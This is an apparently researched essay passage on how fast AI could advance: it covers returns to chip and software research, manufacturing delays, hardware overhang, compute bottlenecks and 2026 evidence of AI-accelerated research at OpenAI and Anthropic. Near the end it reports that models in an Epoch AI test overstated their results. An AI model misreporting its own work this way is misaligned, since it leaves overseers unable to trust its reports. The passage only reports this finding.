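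### How much research a doubling takes

The rate of hardware progress has not risen in proportion to the number of researchers. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found that keeping up the doubling of chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The doubling time has stayed at roughly two years, whereas 18 times the researchers would have cut it to about six weeks if progress were proportional to their number, as in Solomonoff's second equation.

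Economists describe this with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 and that Whitfill and colleagues applied to algorithms in a slightly different form. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it as

(1/A) dA/dt = θ A^(−β) I^λ

The left side is the growth rate of A, the level of technology, which here means chip price-performance. I is research effort and θ is a constant. As before, a larger β means ideas get harder to find more quickly, and λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work.

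Suppose that effort and technology both grow at steady rates. The right side then has to stay constant, so A^β must grow exactly as fast as I^λ. That gives the return to research, r:

r = growth rate of technology / growth rate of research effort = λ/β

You can estimate r from Bloom and colleagues' figures. Research effort rose 18-fold, or 4.2 doublings, over about 43 years ending in the mid-2010s. Chip density doubled about 21.5 times in the same period. Dividing 21.5 by 4.2 gives an r of about 5, so each doubling of research effort has come with about five doublings of density.

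Now let AIs do all the research, and let the budget for running them stay fixed. Every improvement in price-performance buys proportionally more AI researchers, so I grows in step with A. Replacing I with A in the equation gives

(1/A) dA/dt = θ A^(λ−β)

If λ is greater than β, that is, if r is greater than 1, each doubling of technology takes less time than the last. If r equals 1, growth is exponential at a constant rate. If r is below 1, the difficulty of further improvements grows faster than the AI workforce, and progress slows.

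The value of r determines whether growth accelerates, but not how sharply. That depends on the gap between λ and β. The table starts each case with a doubling time of two years:

| Case | λ | β | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Years to a hundredfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed explosion | 1 | 0 | Infinite | 0.50 | 4.0 |
| Historical r, no duplicated work | 1 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.57 | 4.6 |
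| Historical r, much duplicated work | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.76 | 7.0 |
| Break-even | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 13.3 |
| Poor returns | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.41 | 43 |

So progress can accelerate even as ideas get much harder to find. Bloom and colleagues' result refutes Solomonoff's equation but supports his conclusion fairly well, because the 18-fold increase in effort is small compared with the improvement it produced.

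### Does the historical return still apply?

The return has probably fallen. The report behind Tom Davidson's takeoff model, Davidson (2023), *Takeoff speeds report*, compares real spending on semiconductor research with computing power per dollar. It measures effort by the total accumulated since the beginning, because each year's engineers build on everything before them. The growth rates here are changes in natural logarithms:

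| Period | Growth of computing per dollar | Growth of accumulated research | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2008 | 61% | 8.5% | 7.1 |
| 2008–2018 | 23% | 5.4% | 4.3 |
| 2006–2022, GPUs only | 28% | 5.4% | 5.2 |

Davidson used 5.2 and assumed that r would sink towards zero as chips approached their physical limits.

These values depend on whose research you count. According to the same report, Nvidia's own research spending grew by 14% a year from 2005 to 2021. In roughly the same period, the speed per dollar of its datacentre chips grew by 41% a year, or 34% in logarithms. That would make r about 2.4, less than half of Davidson's figure. Erdil and colleagues describe this dependence as a general difficulty. In a young field, a narrow measure of effort can grow much faster than a broad one because it starts from so little. Spending can also overstate effort if it mainly bids up wages. Bloom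 and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light in their study, but gave up because they couldn't decide which research had contributed to it.

Erdil and colleagues also raise a more basic problem. An estimate of r is hard to trust unless the data rule out λ = 0, the hypothesis that research effort has no effect on the pace of progress. They find that the data often can't rule it out, whichever measure of effort they use. They studied chess programs, other software and the productivity of the US economy, but the data on chips are hardly better. Effort and performance have both risen so smoothly that almost any two such series would produce a plausible r. Nobody seriously believes that chips would improve without engineers, but the record contains no large, sudden increase in chip research, of the kind AI would bring, that could show how much faster progress would go.

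An AI also replaces only part of what goes into research. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, which they call a rough research note, start from r = 5 for all inputs together and adjust it step by step:

- Human thinking makes up perhaps 60% of the inputs, and the rest is equipment and materials. Counting only the thinking lowers r to 3.
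- Better chips allow developers to train more capable models as well as run more copies. This might double r to 6.
- Returns fall as engineers use up the easier improvements, which brings r down to about 4.
- Experts expect the current kind of chip to run into limits, which lowers it by a further amount that they leave open.

They conclude that r is "comfortably above 1" and put the chance that chip research would accelerate on its own at about 65%. The second adjustment is the shakiest, since it assumes that a model trained with twice the compute gets twice as much research done for each operation it performs. Without it, r would be about 2 after the same reduction for falling returns.

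The first adjustment may be too small. Multiplying r by 60% assumes that more thinking can always make up for missing equipment, with diminishing returns, so a hundred times as much thinking counts as 100^0.6, or about 16, times as much research. But if 40% of a chip project's time goes on experiments that no amount of thinking can shorten, even infinitely fast engineers could speed up the project only 2.5-fold. The truth is probably between the two, because good engineers can replace some experiments with simulations and choose the others better. A 2.5-fold speedup would still be a big change, since price-performance would at first double every eight months instead of every 1.7 years.

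### Money before automation

AI could speed up chip research before it can do any of that research itself, by making chips more profitable. When Davidson wrote, the world was spending about $70 billion a year on semiconductor research, and that spending had been growing by 4 or 5% a year. He guessed that it could grow by about 17% a year once governments and companies recognised what AI was worth. For comparison, US spending on defence research grew by 15% a year between 1950 and 1962, and spending on space research grew by 36% a year between 1954 and 1966, though from a small base. If spending on semiconductor research grew by 17% a year and r were 5.2, computing per dollar would eventually double about every nine months.

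"Eventually" is more than ten years away, because progress depends on accumulated research. If spending has always grown by 4% a year, the stock of past research is worth about 25 years of current spending. If spending then starts growing by 17% a year, the additions are small at first relative to that stock, which grows by about 7% a year after five years and 11% after ten. More money for human engineers would therefore do rather little within a decade.

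AI researchers could arrive much more abruptly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that AI cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times faster than human cognitive labour, so once AI can do hardware research, it could soon supply many times the human effort. A tenfold jump in research effort would add another 25 years' worth of research in two and a half years. With r = 5.2, that means 5.2 doublings, a 37-fold gain, if ten times as many researchers get ten times as much done. That gain would also require designing, making and installing several new generations of chips in those two and a half years.

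### From design to volume production

A chip starts as a plan for how its parts will divide up the work. Engineers describe the circuits in a hardware programming language, check them in simulations, arrange the blocks and wires, and send the finished pattern to a factory. The factory makes a first batch, and engineers test it and correct any faults before volume production begins. Better transistors take longer to develop because they need new materials, new machines and a new manufacturing process.

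| Stage | Usual time | What AI labour could shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Designing and checking a chip | One to several years | Most of it, since the work is done on computers |
| Printing the first batch | Months | Little, since each wafer goes through a long series of physical steps |
| Testing and correcting it | Months | Finding the faults, but not reprinting the chip |
| Printing enough chips to matter | About a year | Little, without more factories |
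| Developing a new process | About three years from TSMC's N2 to A14 | Analysis and simulation, but not the trial wafers |
| Building a factory | Two to five years | Planning now, construction only with capable robots |

The range for factories comes from Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, and the one-year estimate for printing comes from Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). A factory can start printing a new design within weeks of receiving it, they note, but the new chips are of little use until there are a lot of them. Nvidia's revenue from AI chips had been doubling about every twelve months. If the number of chips doubles at the same rate, it takes a year to print as many new chips as already exist. A developer who reserved the new chips for its largest training runs could benefit sooner.

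A fixed delay changes the speed explosion completely. Suppose that the first doubling takes two years, of which some part is thinking, which gets faster with the chips, and the rest is manufacturing, which doesn't:

| Manufacturing time per doubling | Time for seven doublings (128-fold) | Doubling time in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 years | Zero |
| 6 months | 6.5 years | 6 months |
| 12 months | 9 years | 12 months |
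| All 24 months | 14 years | 24 months |

With any delay, growth no longer becomes infinite but settles at one doubling per manufacturing cycle, however fast the designers think. Even so, AI engineers would cut the time needed for a hundredfold gain from more than thirteen years to between six and nine. They could also try to shorten the delay, for example by designing factories that are quicker to build. Davidson and colleagues expect the delays to shrink as AI improves.

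AI engineers could avoid much of the delay of developing a new manufacturing process by improving chips in ways that don't require one. They could rearrange the same transistors, as Nvidia did with tensor cores, or find better ways to package existing dies. But the easiest improvements of this kind have already been made, and the deeper ones depend on slow work in factories.

### AI in chip design so far

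AI has already designed parts of commercial chips. The best-known case is Google's AlphaChip, which decides where to put a chip's large blocks, such as its memories. In a 2021 paper in *Nature*, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues reported that it could produce a layout in under six hours that was at least as good as one that had taken human experts months. Google has since used it in several generations of its own AI chips.

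Other chip designers disputed the result. Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, tried to reproduce the method and found that older algorithms and commercial software often did as well or better. Google's researchers answered that the group hadn't first trained the system on earlier chips, which was central to the method, and had given it much less computing power. The dispute is over whether AlphaChip beats the best conventional tools, which had automated a lot of layout work long before. Even if it clearly does, it would speed up a stage that was no longer mainly manual.

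AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, can work on a wider range of problems. It uses language models to propose changes to a program, tests them automatically and builds on the ones that work. It removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit that engineers had already heavily optimised, and Google included the change in a forthcoming AI chip. It also found a better way to divide up matrix multiplications on existing chips, which made one important routine 23% faster and cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. This second change took effect immediately because it didn't require a new chip.

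Some newer firms want to automate much more of the chip design process. Goldie and Mirhoseini founded one of them, Ricursive Intelligence, in 2025. It aims to have AI design chips that would then be used to train better AI.

All of these successes are in work that a computer can score automatically. A program can measure a layout's wire length or check whether a circuit gives the same answers as before. Choosing a chip architecture for AI models that will exist in three years is much harder to score, and so is working out why a new process yields too many faulty chips. The effect on the whole cycle is still small. If layout takes three months of a two-year project, an AI that did it instantly would shorten the project by an eighth. None of this has visibly changed the trend in price-performance, and there are several other explanations for the recent rise.

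### Better chips and more chips

AI could increase computing power by improving each chip or by making more of them. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* treats these as separate feedback loops, alongside a third in which AI improves its own software:

| What AI improves | Work it takes over | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | About three months to train a new model | 50% | About 10¹²-fold |
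| Chip technology | Research at Nvidia, TSMC, their suppliers and rivals | Months to adapt factories, many more to print the chips | 65% | About 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production | Mining, construction and factory work | Years to build factories | 80% | About 10⁵-fold |

The room for growth is measured in effective compute. Davidson and colleagues call the numbers very rough, and the probabilities don't account for regulation, conflict or anything else people might do to slow things down.

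The current kind of chip can achieve only about a hundredfold of the millionfold improvement possible in chip technology, which agrees with the limit that Ho and colleagues calculated for energy efficiency. With an r of 5, AI engineers would achieve that hundredfold gain in five to seven years even without delays, and returns would already be falling as they approached it. The growth rate would rise only briefly before they needed a new technology to continue. Reaching the full millionfold would take chips that operate close to the Landauer limit, and nobody knows how to make those.

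The case for acceleration in chip production is simpler. If robots can build everything a chip factory needs, including more robots, then twice as many robots can build twice as much, which gives an r of 1. Any improvement in the robots' design raises r above 1. Scarce raw materials could lower it, although people have generally found ways around past shortages. The estimate of a further 10⁵-fold growth assumes energy collected on Earth. Capturing all of the sun's output would add another nine orders of magnitude, but this has little relevance to the next few decades.

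Growth also starts most slowly in factories. Davidson estimated in 2023 that even with enormous demand, the world could expand chip production by only about 22% a year, doubling it every three years. He based this partly on the two to five years it takes to build a factory and partly on the growth of munitions production in the Second World War, which was mostly between 20% and 45% a year. Spending on AI chips has since grown much faster, by about 70% a year. But that growth could come from diverting factory capacity from other products, as the shortage of memory for phones and computers shows, and the capacity that can be diverted is limited.

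For an upper limit on speed, Davidson and colleagues point to fruit flies, which can double their numbers, and so their total brainpower, within days. They admit that a fly's brain can't run arbitrary programs and that flexible computing hardware may take longer to make. The example shows that it is physically possible to build complex information-processing equipment that fast, but it is little evidence of how fast factories that need EUV machines and purified silicon could do so.

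The loops reinforce one another. If doubling research effort yields 0.8 doublings in software and 0.7 in chip technology, neither would accelerate alone, but together they yield 1.5 doublings of effective compute, so progress accelerates. This is why Davidson and colleagues give a 75% chance of acceleration to software and chip technology combined, and 90% to all three loops. If the loops were independent, their separate odds would imply a 96.5% chance that at least one exceeded the threshold. The 90% estimate allows for them failing together, for instance if extra intelligence turns out to help little with research in general.

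They expect AI to automate chip research after software research. AI companies can record their own researchers' work and train models on it, but much of what chip engineers know passes from one specialist to another inside firms that don't develop AI. Chip research tasks are also more varied, and the results often depend on physical experiments. Chip production would come last, because it needs advanced robots. In the scenario they call "bumpy", software improves about a thousandfold in a rapid burst and then stalls. Further progress then depends on better chips and new factories, and is slow at first. In another scenario, software improves much further during the burst, producing AI good enough to shorten the delays in hardware before software progress stalls.

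Software progress would still mostly speed up before hardware progress even if AI took over both kinds of research on the same day. Developers can train a new model in three months, so they could go through about four generations of software in the year it takes to print a large stock of new chips.

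## Could AI advance quickly without better chips?

An AI developer who can't get better chips can still use more of the existing ones, or write software that gets more out of them. If either could make AI much more capable within a year or two, the pace of chip design would have little effect on the length of the window.

### Hardware overhang

Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg considered the first possibility, that software and not hardware is holding AI back, in *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity* (2010). In that case, by the time programmers build the first human-level AI, computing will be cheap enough for its owners to run many copies almost immediately. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon called this stock of cheap computing power a "computing overhang" in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012). The usual term now is "hardware overhang".

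If the first capable system ran on 1% of the world's AI chips, moving it onto all of them would expand it a hundredfold without any new chips. A buyer with a fixed budget would wait eleven and a half years for the same gain from better chips. Copying software takes hours, so most of the delay would come from getting access to the chips, which other people own and use. The owners would have good reason to rent them out if the new system earned more per chip than their existing work.

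The overhang grows while the software is late. If a system would need a share s of today's chips, and the total computing power of the world's chips grows by a factor g each year, then after t years the system could expand by a factor of

g^t / s

The combined computing power of new AI chips has been growing 2.5-fold a year, and if that continues, the stock will eventually grow at the same rate. At that rate, a system that would need 1% of today's stock would need only 0.16% of the stock two years later, and could expand 625-fold before using all of it. If spending stayed flat and only price-performance improved, the system could still expand about 220-fold.

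The same arithmetic is an argument against pausing AI development while chip production goes on. Compute for the largest training runs has been growing fivefold a year. After a two-year pause, a developer with enough chips could increase training compute 25-fold at once, without the intermediate models from which people would have learned what to expect.

This assumes that companies would keep buying chips during the pause, which they might do if the chips had other uses. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models to more secure facilities, and the computing power it gave them for one kind of training fell by 59% in a week. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), other models took up about 85% of the computing power Astra lost. One week at one company is weak evidence, but it suggests that a pause covering only the most capable models could barely reduce demand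 for chips. A broader pause would probably reduce both demand and the overhang.

The 1% figure is the weakest part of the overhang argument today. By 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30% of the world's AI computing power. Even if they took all the rest, they would have only three to five times as much. An overhang did build up between 1960 and 1990, when computers improved enormously but AI researchers kept buying cheaper ones.

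However, those shares cover training, experiments and every customer's requests, and running a single copy of a finished model takes very little computing power. Suppose a developer trains a model with 200 billion weights on 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice. If the chips were as efficient at running the model as at training it, they could generate about ten million tokens a second, enough for a million copies generating ten tokens a second each. This part of the overhang argument therefore still holds, because anyone who can afford to train a capable system can also afford to run a great many copies of it.

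### A software intelligence explosion

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson ask what would happen if all those copies took over AI research. They hold the stock of chips fixed, so all further progress has to come from software.

Their toy model measures progress in research papers. At first the chips can run one AI, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, the AI needs half as much computing, so the same chips can run two AIs, and so on:

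| Case | Papers needed for each doubling | Months for each doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Fizzle | 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 |
| Explosion | 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases. In the fizzle, each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, but the workforce only doubles, so progress slows. In the explosion, the workforce also doubles, but each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, so progress speeds up. The times in the second row add up to eight months, so efficiency in the model becomes infinite at that point. Physical limits would stop the growth earlier.

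The condition for acceleration is the same as for chip research. It requires that r, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of all the research done so far, is greater than 1. Eth and Davidson rely mainly on Epoch AI's estimates for several kinds of software:

| Software | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 1.1 |
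| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning by trial and error (data needed) | 1.6 |
| Solving logic puzzles with true-or-false variables | 3.5 |

They consider image recognition the most relevant of these to advanced AI, though its range for r is 0.8 to 2.4. Preliminary work at Epoch AI suggested that r is at least as high for language models.

The estimates cover only efficiency, so Eth and Davidson at most double r for techniques such as fine-tuning that multiply the gains from better training, and perhaps double it again for entirely new abilities. That gives a range of 1 to 4. They then halve that range, to between 0.5 and 2, because all the data come from years when researchers were getting increasing amounts of compute. The result depends heavily on the two upward adjustments, which are little more than informed guesses. Without them, halving the figure for image recognition to allow for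 fixed hardware gives an r of 0.7, and progress slows down.

But progress could still be fast for a while. Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency now doubles about every six months, and that automated researchers might at first cut this to a month or two. If the first doubling takes one month and r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. At the current rate, chip buyers need eight and a half years to gain as much. If r is 3 instead, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, and the fifth takes less than five days.

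The first automated researchers may also be slow and expensive. If an AI had to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. Eth and Davidson expect better software to make them faster and cheaper soon afterwards.

### Can thinking replace experiments?

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes compute. If the stock of chips is fixed, a million automated researchers have to share the same chips for their experiments, and they also need chips to run on.

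Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Researchers can also learn about large models from small ones. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Abundant AI labour could catch mistakes before an experiment starts, choose the most informative experiments and stop each one as soon as the result is clear. Some improvements, such as giving an existing model better instructions or tools, need little compute.

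They concede that these workarounds could slow progress. They also suggest that some algorithms may be useful only above a certain scale, so researchers may have found easy improvements each time they got more compute. With fixed chips, researchers would have no new scales to explore.

In a small experiment reported in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with published methods and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times more efficient. Together, these gains made training 44 times more efficient in six years, which is a doubling every 13 months. This is slower than Epoch AI's estimate for language models, which Eth and Davidson use, of a doubling every eight months.

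Some methods may help only in large models, which would explain part of the gap. Patel and Han used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP per model, about a two-millionth of GPT-4's training compute. The gap may also exist partly because they measured performance differently and because the leading companies don't publish their best methods.

Economists describe how easily one input can replace another by its elasticity of substitution, σ. Let L be research labour and C the compute for experiments. If both start at 1 and matter equally, then

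research effort = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

When σ is exactly 1, this becomes the square root of L × C. If compute stays fixed while labour grows, research speeds up by these factors:

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2.6 | 4.6 | 36 | No limit |

Most estimates of σ for labour and capital in the wider economy are below 1. But they are based on human workers and ordinary machinery, so they may be a poor guide to AI research.

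Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ for AI research directly in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Two versions of their model gave contradictory estimates. σ is about 2.6 in one, so labour replaces compute easily, and about zero in the other, so labour can't replace compute at all.

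The two versions differ in their second input. The first uses compute itself. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and companies bought far more of it per researcher, as you would expect if one could replace the other. The second version uses experiments at close to the scale of the leading models. These became more expensive as the models grew, yet companies kept paying for them, as you would expect if the experiments were essential. So the answer depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small models, and data from four companies over eleven years are too limited to settle that.

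Training time is another possible bottleneck, since a new frontier model can take months to train. Eth and Davidson argue that developers could use part of each software gain to shorten the next run. If training became 30 times more efficient, developers could finish in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain left for a better model. Eth and Davidson expect retraining to delay an intelligence explosion rather than prevent it.

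### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad rejects a stronger claim, that self-improving AI will keep accelerating until it is far more intelligent than any human. He argues that this claim is extraordinary and that its defenders haven't provided the extraordinary evidence it needs. The philosopher David Chalmers, for instance, argued in 2010 that each generation of AI would design a better one. His argument assumes that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, and Thorstad sees little reason to believe this.

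Thorstad adds several reasons to expect a slowdown. Good ideas get harder to find, as shown by the growing number of researchers needed to sustain Moore's law. The slowest part of any process with many parts limits the speed of the whole. Physical limits rule out indefinite growth. And in fields such as chess and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear improvement.

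These objections work well against anyone who thinks acceleration follows from self-improvement alone. They are less effective against Eth and Davidson, who already include the growing difficulty of research in r and expect physical limits to end the process eventually. Harder ideas prevent an explosion only if r is below 1. Comparisons with chess like Felten's depend on the units used to measure a player's strength.

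The argument about bottlenecks is the strongest. If σ is 0.5, even unlimited labour can only double the pace of research. But a short window doesn't require indefinite acceleration. AI could have very large effects after a burst of a few orders of magnitude, and Thorstad's objections don't rule that out.

### AI research in 2026

By mid-August 2026, AI agents at OpenAI were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a human in the research organisation worked. Each researcher was running more experiments than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, although available compute had also grown a lot. Agents did very little of the high-level planning. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the agents' successes involved at least one human intervention.

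The agents have improved quickly since the spring. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the company's estimates of how often they finish research tasks with no human help:

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

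Real research is evidently harder for agents than benchmarks are. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculated that benchmark trends imply agents can handle tasks 33 times longer than those OpenAI's agents complete with 80% reliability in the company's own work.

Some researchers run up AI agent bills of as much as $23,000 a day (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*), so the agents' work already uses a noticeable amount of computing. OpenAI says compute may become a more important limit as AI removes others.

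#### Has AI doubled the pace at Anthropic?

More agent work doesn't necessarily mean faster progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at progress itself, using an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't check that attribution because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

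If METR is right, AI must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked backwards from the result:

- Effective compute grows through both training compute and better software. If only software sped up, it had to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty.
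- Cotra assumes that labour and compute for experiments matter equally and that σ is 1. Labour then has to grow by the square of the speedup, or 4 to 9 times.
- Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the figure to about 10.

Anthropic's staff informally put their own speedup at about 12 times. The agreement is encouraging, but people are poor judges of their own productivity.

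On this account, labour rose about tenfold and software progress sped up two to three times. A σ of 0.5 would have capped the speedup at twofold. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, similarly concludes that the evidence rules out the strongest views about compute bottlenecks. The evidence doesn't rule out a bottleneck that appears later. With σ at 0.8, a tenfold increase in labour speeds research up 2.7 times, which fits Cotra's figures, but no increase in labour can speed it up more than 16 times.

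The conclusion weakens if something other than AI labour caused part of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If a company doubles both, progress doubles, and compute accounts for 45% of the gain. Tadepalli estimates that AI's share of the acceleration falls from 80% to less than half after allowing for extra research compute. In that case, Anthropic's progress depended much more on getting additional chips.

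A simpler explanation may be that Anthropic got the same one-time boost from training models to reason as OpenAI did, but later. The blogger nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. A one-time boost would explain why each company sped up once, and why the frontier as a whole isn't moving four times as fast as before.

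A randomised trial is the best way to separate AI's effect from other factors. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants spent eight hours making a training program run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took 4.4 hours to reach the level the others reached in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. This is good evidence that newer models help more, but the pilot covers only one well-defined task and doesn't show how much either model helps compared with working alone.

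#### Faster pretraining at OpenAI

OpenAI's pretraining also improved abruptly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated that its models' loss has been falling by 0.156 a year since February 2026, about seven times as fast as before. A hundredfold increase in compute lowered Chinchilla's loss by about 0.12 under DeepMind's scaling law. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different kinds of text, but better chips can't account for nearly that much improvement in a year.

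AI-assisted research could explain the fast decline, but so could a hardware overhang at OpenAI. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years while its stock of chips grew. Once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of ordinary human research and a backlog of computing power at the same time. If so, the fast decline should end when OpenAI has used up the backlog.

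Anthropic has since published its own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). That curve falls over time too, but Kaplan notes that loss doesn't capture the later stage of training, when models learn to solve problems and write code.

#### Inventing a training method

To run AI research on their own, models would also have to come up with new ideas. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of this at Epoch AI. The researchers chose a recent training technique, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, and asked models that had never seen the technique to invent something as good.

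The models ran experiments costing thousands of dollars. The best model achieved 15% of the improvement from the human technique, and the models overstated their results. This is the clearest evidence that AI couldn't yet replace human researchers in the autumn of 2026. But it covers only one technique, and the agents OpenAI measured doubled their success rate on short tasks in seven months.

### Estimates of the window

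Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) gave the best-known estimate of how long AI would take to go from readily doing 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to being able to do all of them. His median was about three years, with a 25% chance of less than one year and an 80% chance of less than ten.

In Davidson's central case, closing the gap takes ten thousand times as much effective compute. If price-performance improved by 49% a year and nothing else changed, that would take 23 years. In a three-year window, better chips at that rate would contribute a factor of 3.3, or 13% of the four orders of magnitude needed. Davidson's window is short because spending rises and AI speeds up research on both software and chips.

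Later forecasts mostly start from the automation of AI research, so their windows open later:

- *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, has nine months between an AI that outperforms the best human programmers and superintelligence.
- Kokotajlo's December 2025 medians put one to two years between automated coding and an AI that could replace a company's research staff.
- Davidson and Tom Houlden, in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), start from the full automation of AI research. They give about a 60% chance that software alone would then compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.
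- Cotra starts from the doubled pace at Anthropic and gets superintelligence within a year, if the acceleration compounds. Cotra calls this a naive extrapolation.

You can roughly compare these with the 2023 estimate by how long each pace would take to cover Davidson's four orders of magnitude. Effective compute now grows by a little over one order of magnitude a year, so it would take nearly four years at the current pace, or about fifteen months if three years of progress happened in one.

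In November 2026, Davidson thought METR's findings made an intelligence explosion more likely, but he was still unsure whether one would happen. Even without one, he expected automated research to make AI progress two to three times as fast. At that pace, four orders of magnitude would take fifteen to twenty-three months.

The number of orders of magnitude needed is at least as uncertain as the speed. All these times would halve if AI needs only two to go from modest to very large effects, and double if it needs eight. With eight, developers are also more likely to reach limits on experiments or run out of easy software improvements along the way, and they would then have to wait for more or better chips.

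Davidson's endpoint is also an AI that could do every cognitive task, whether or not anyone is using it. Companies and governments would still have to adopt it, and work that needs robots or new factories would take even longer.
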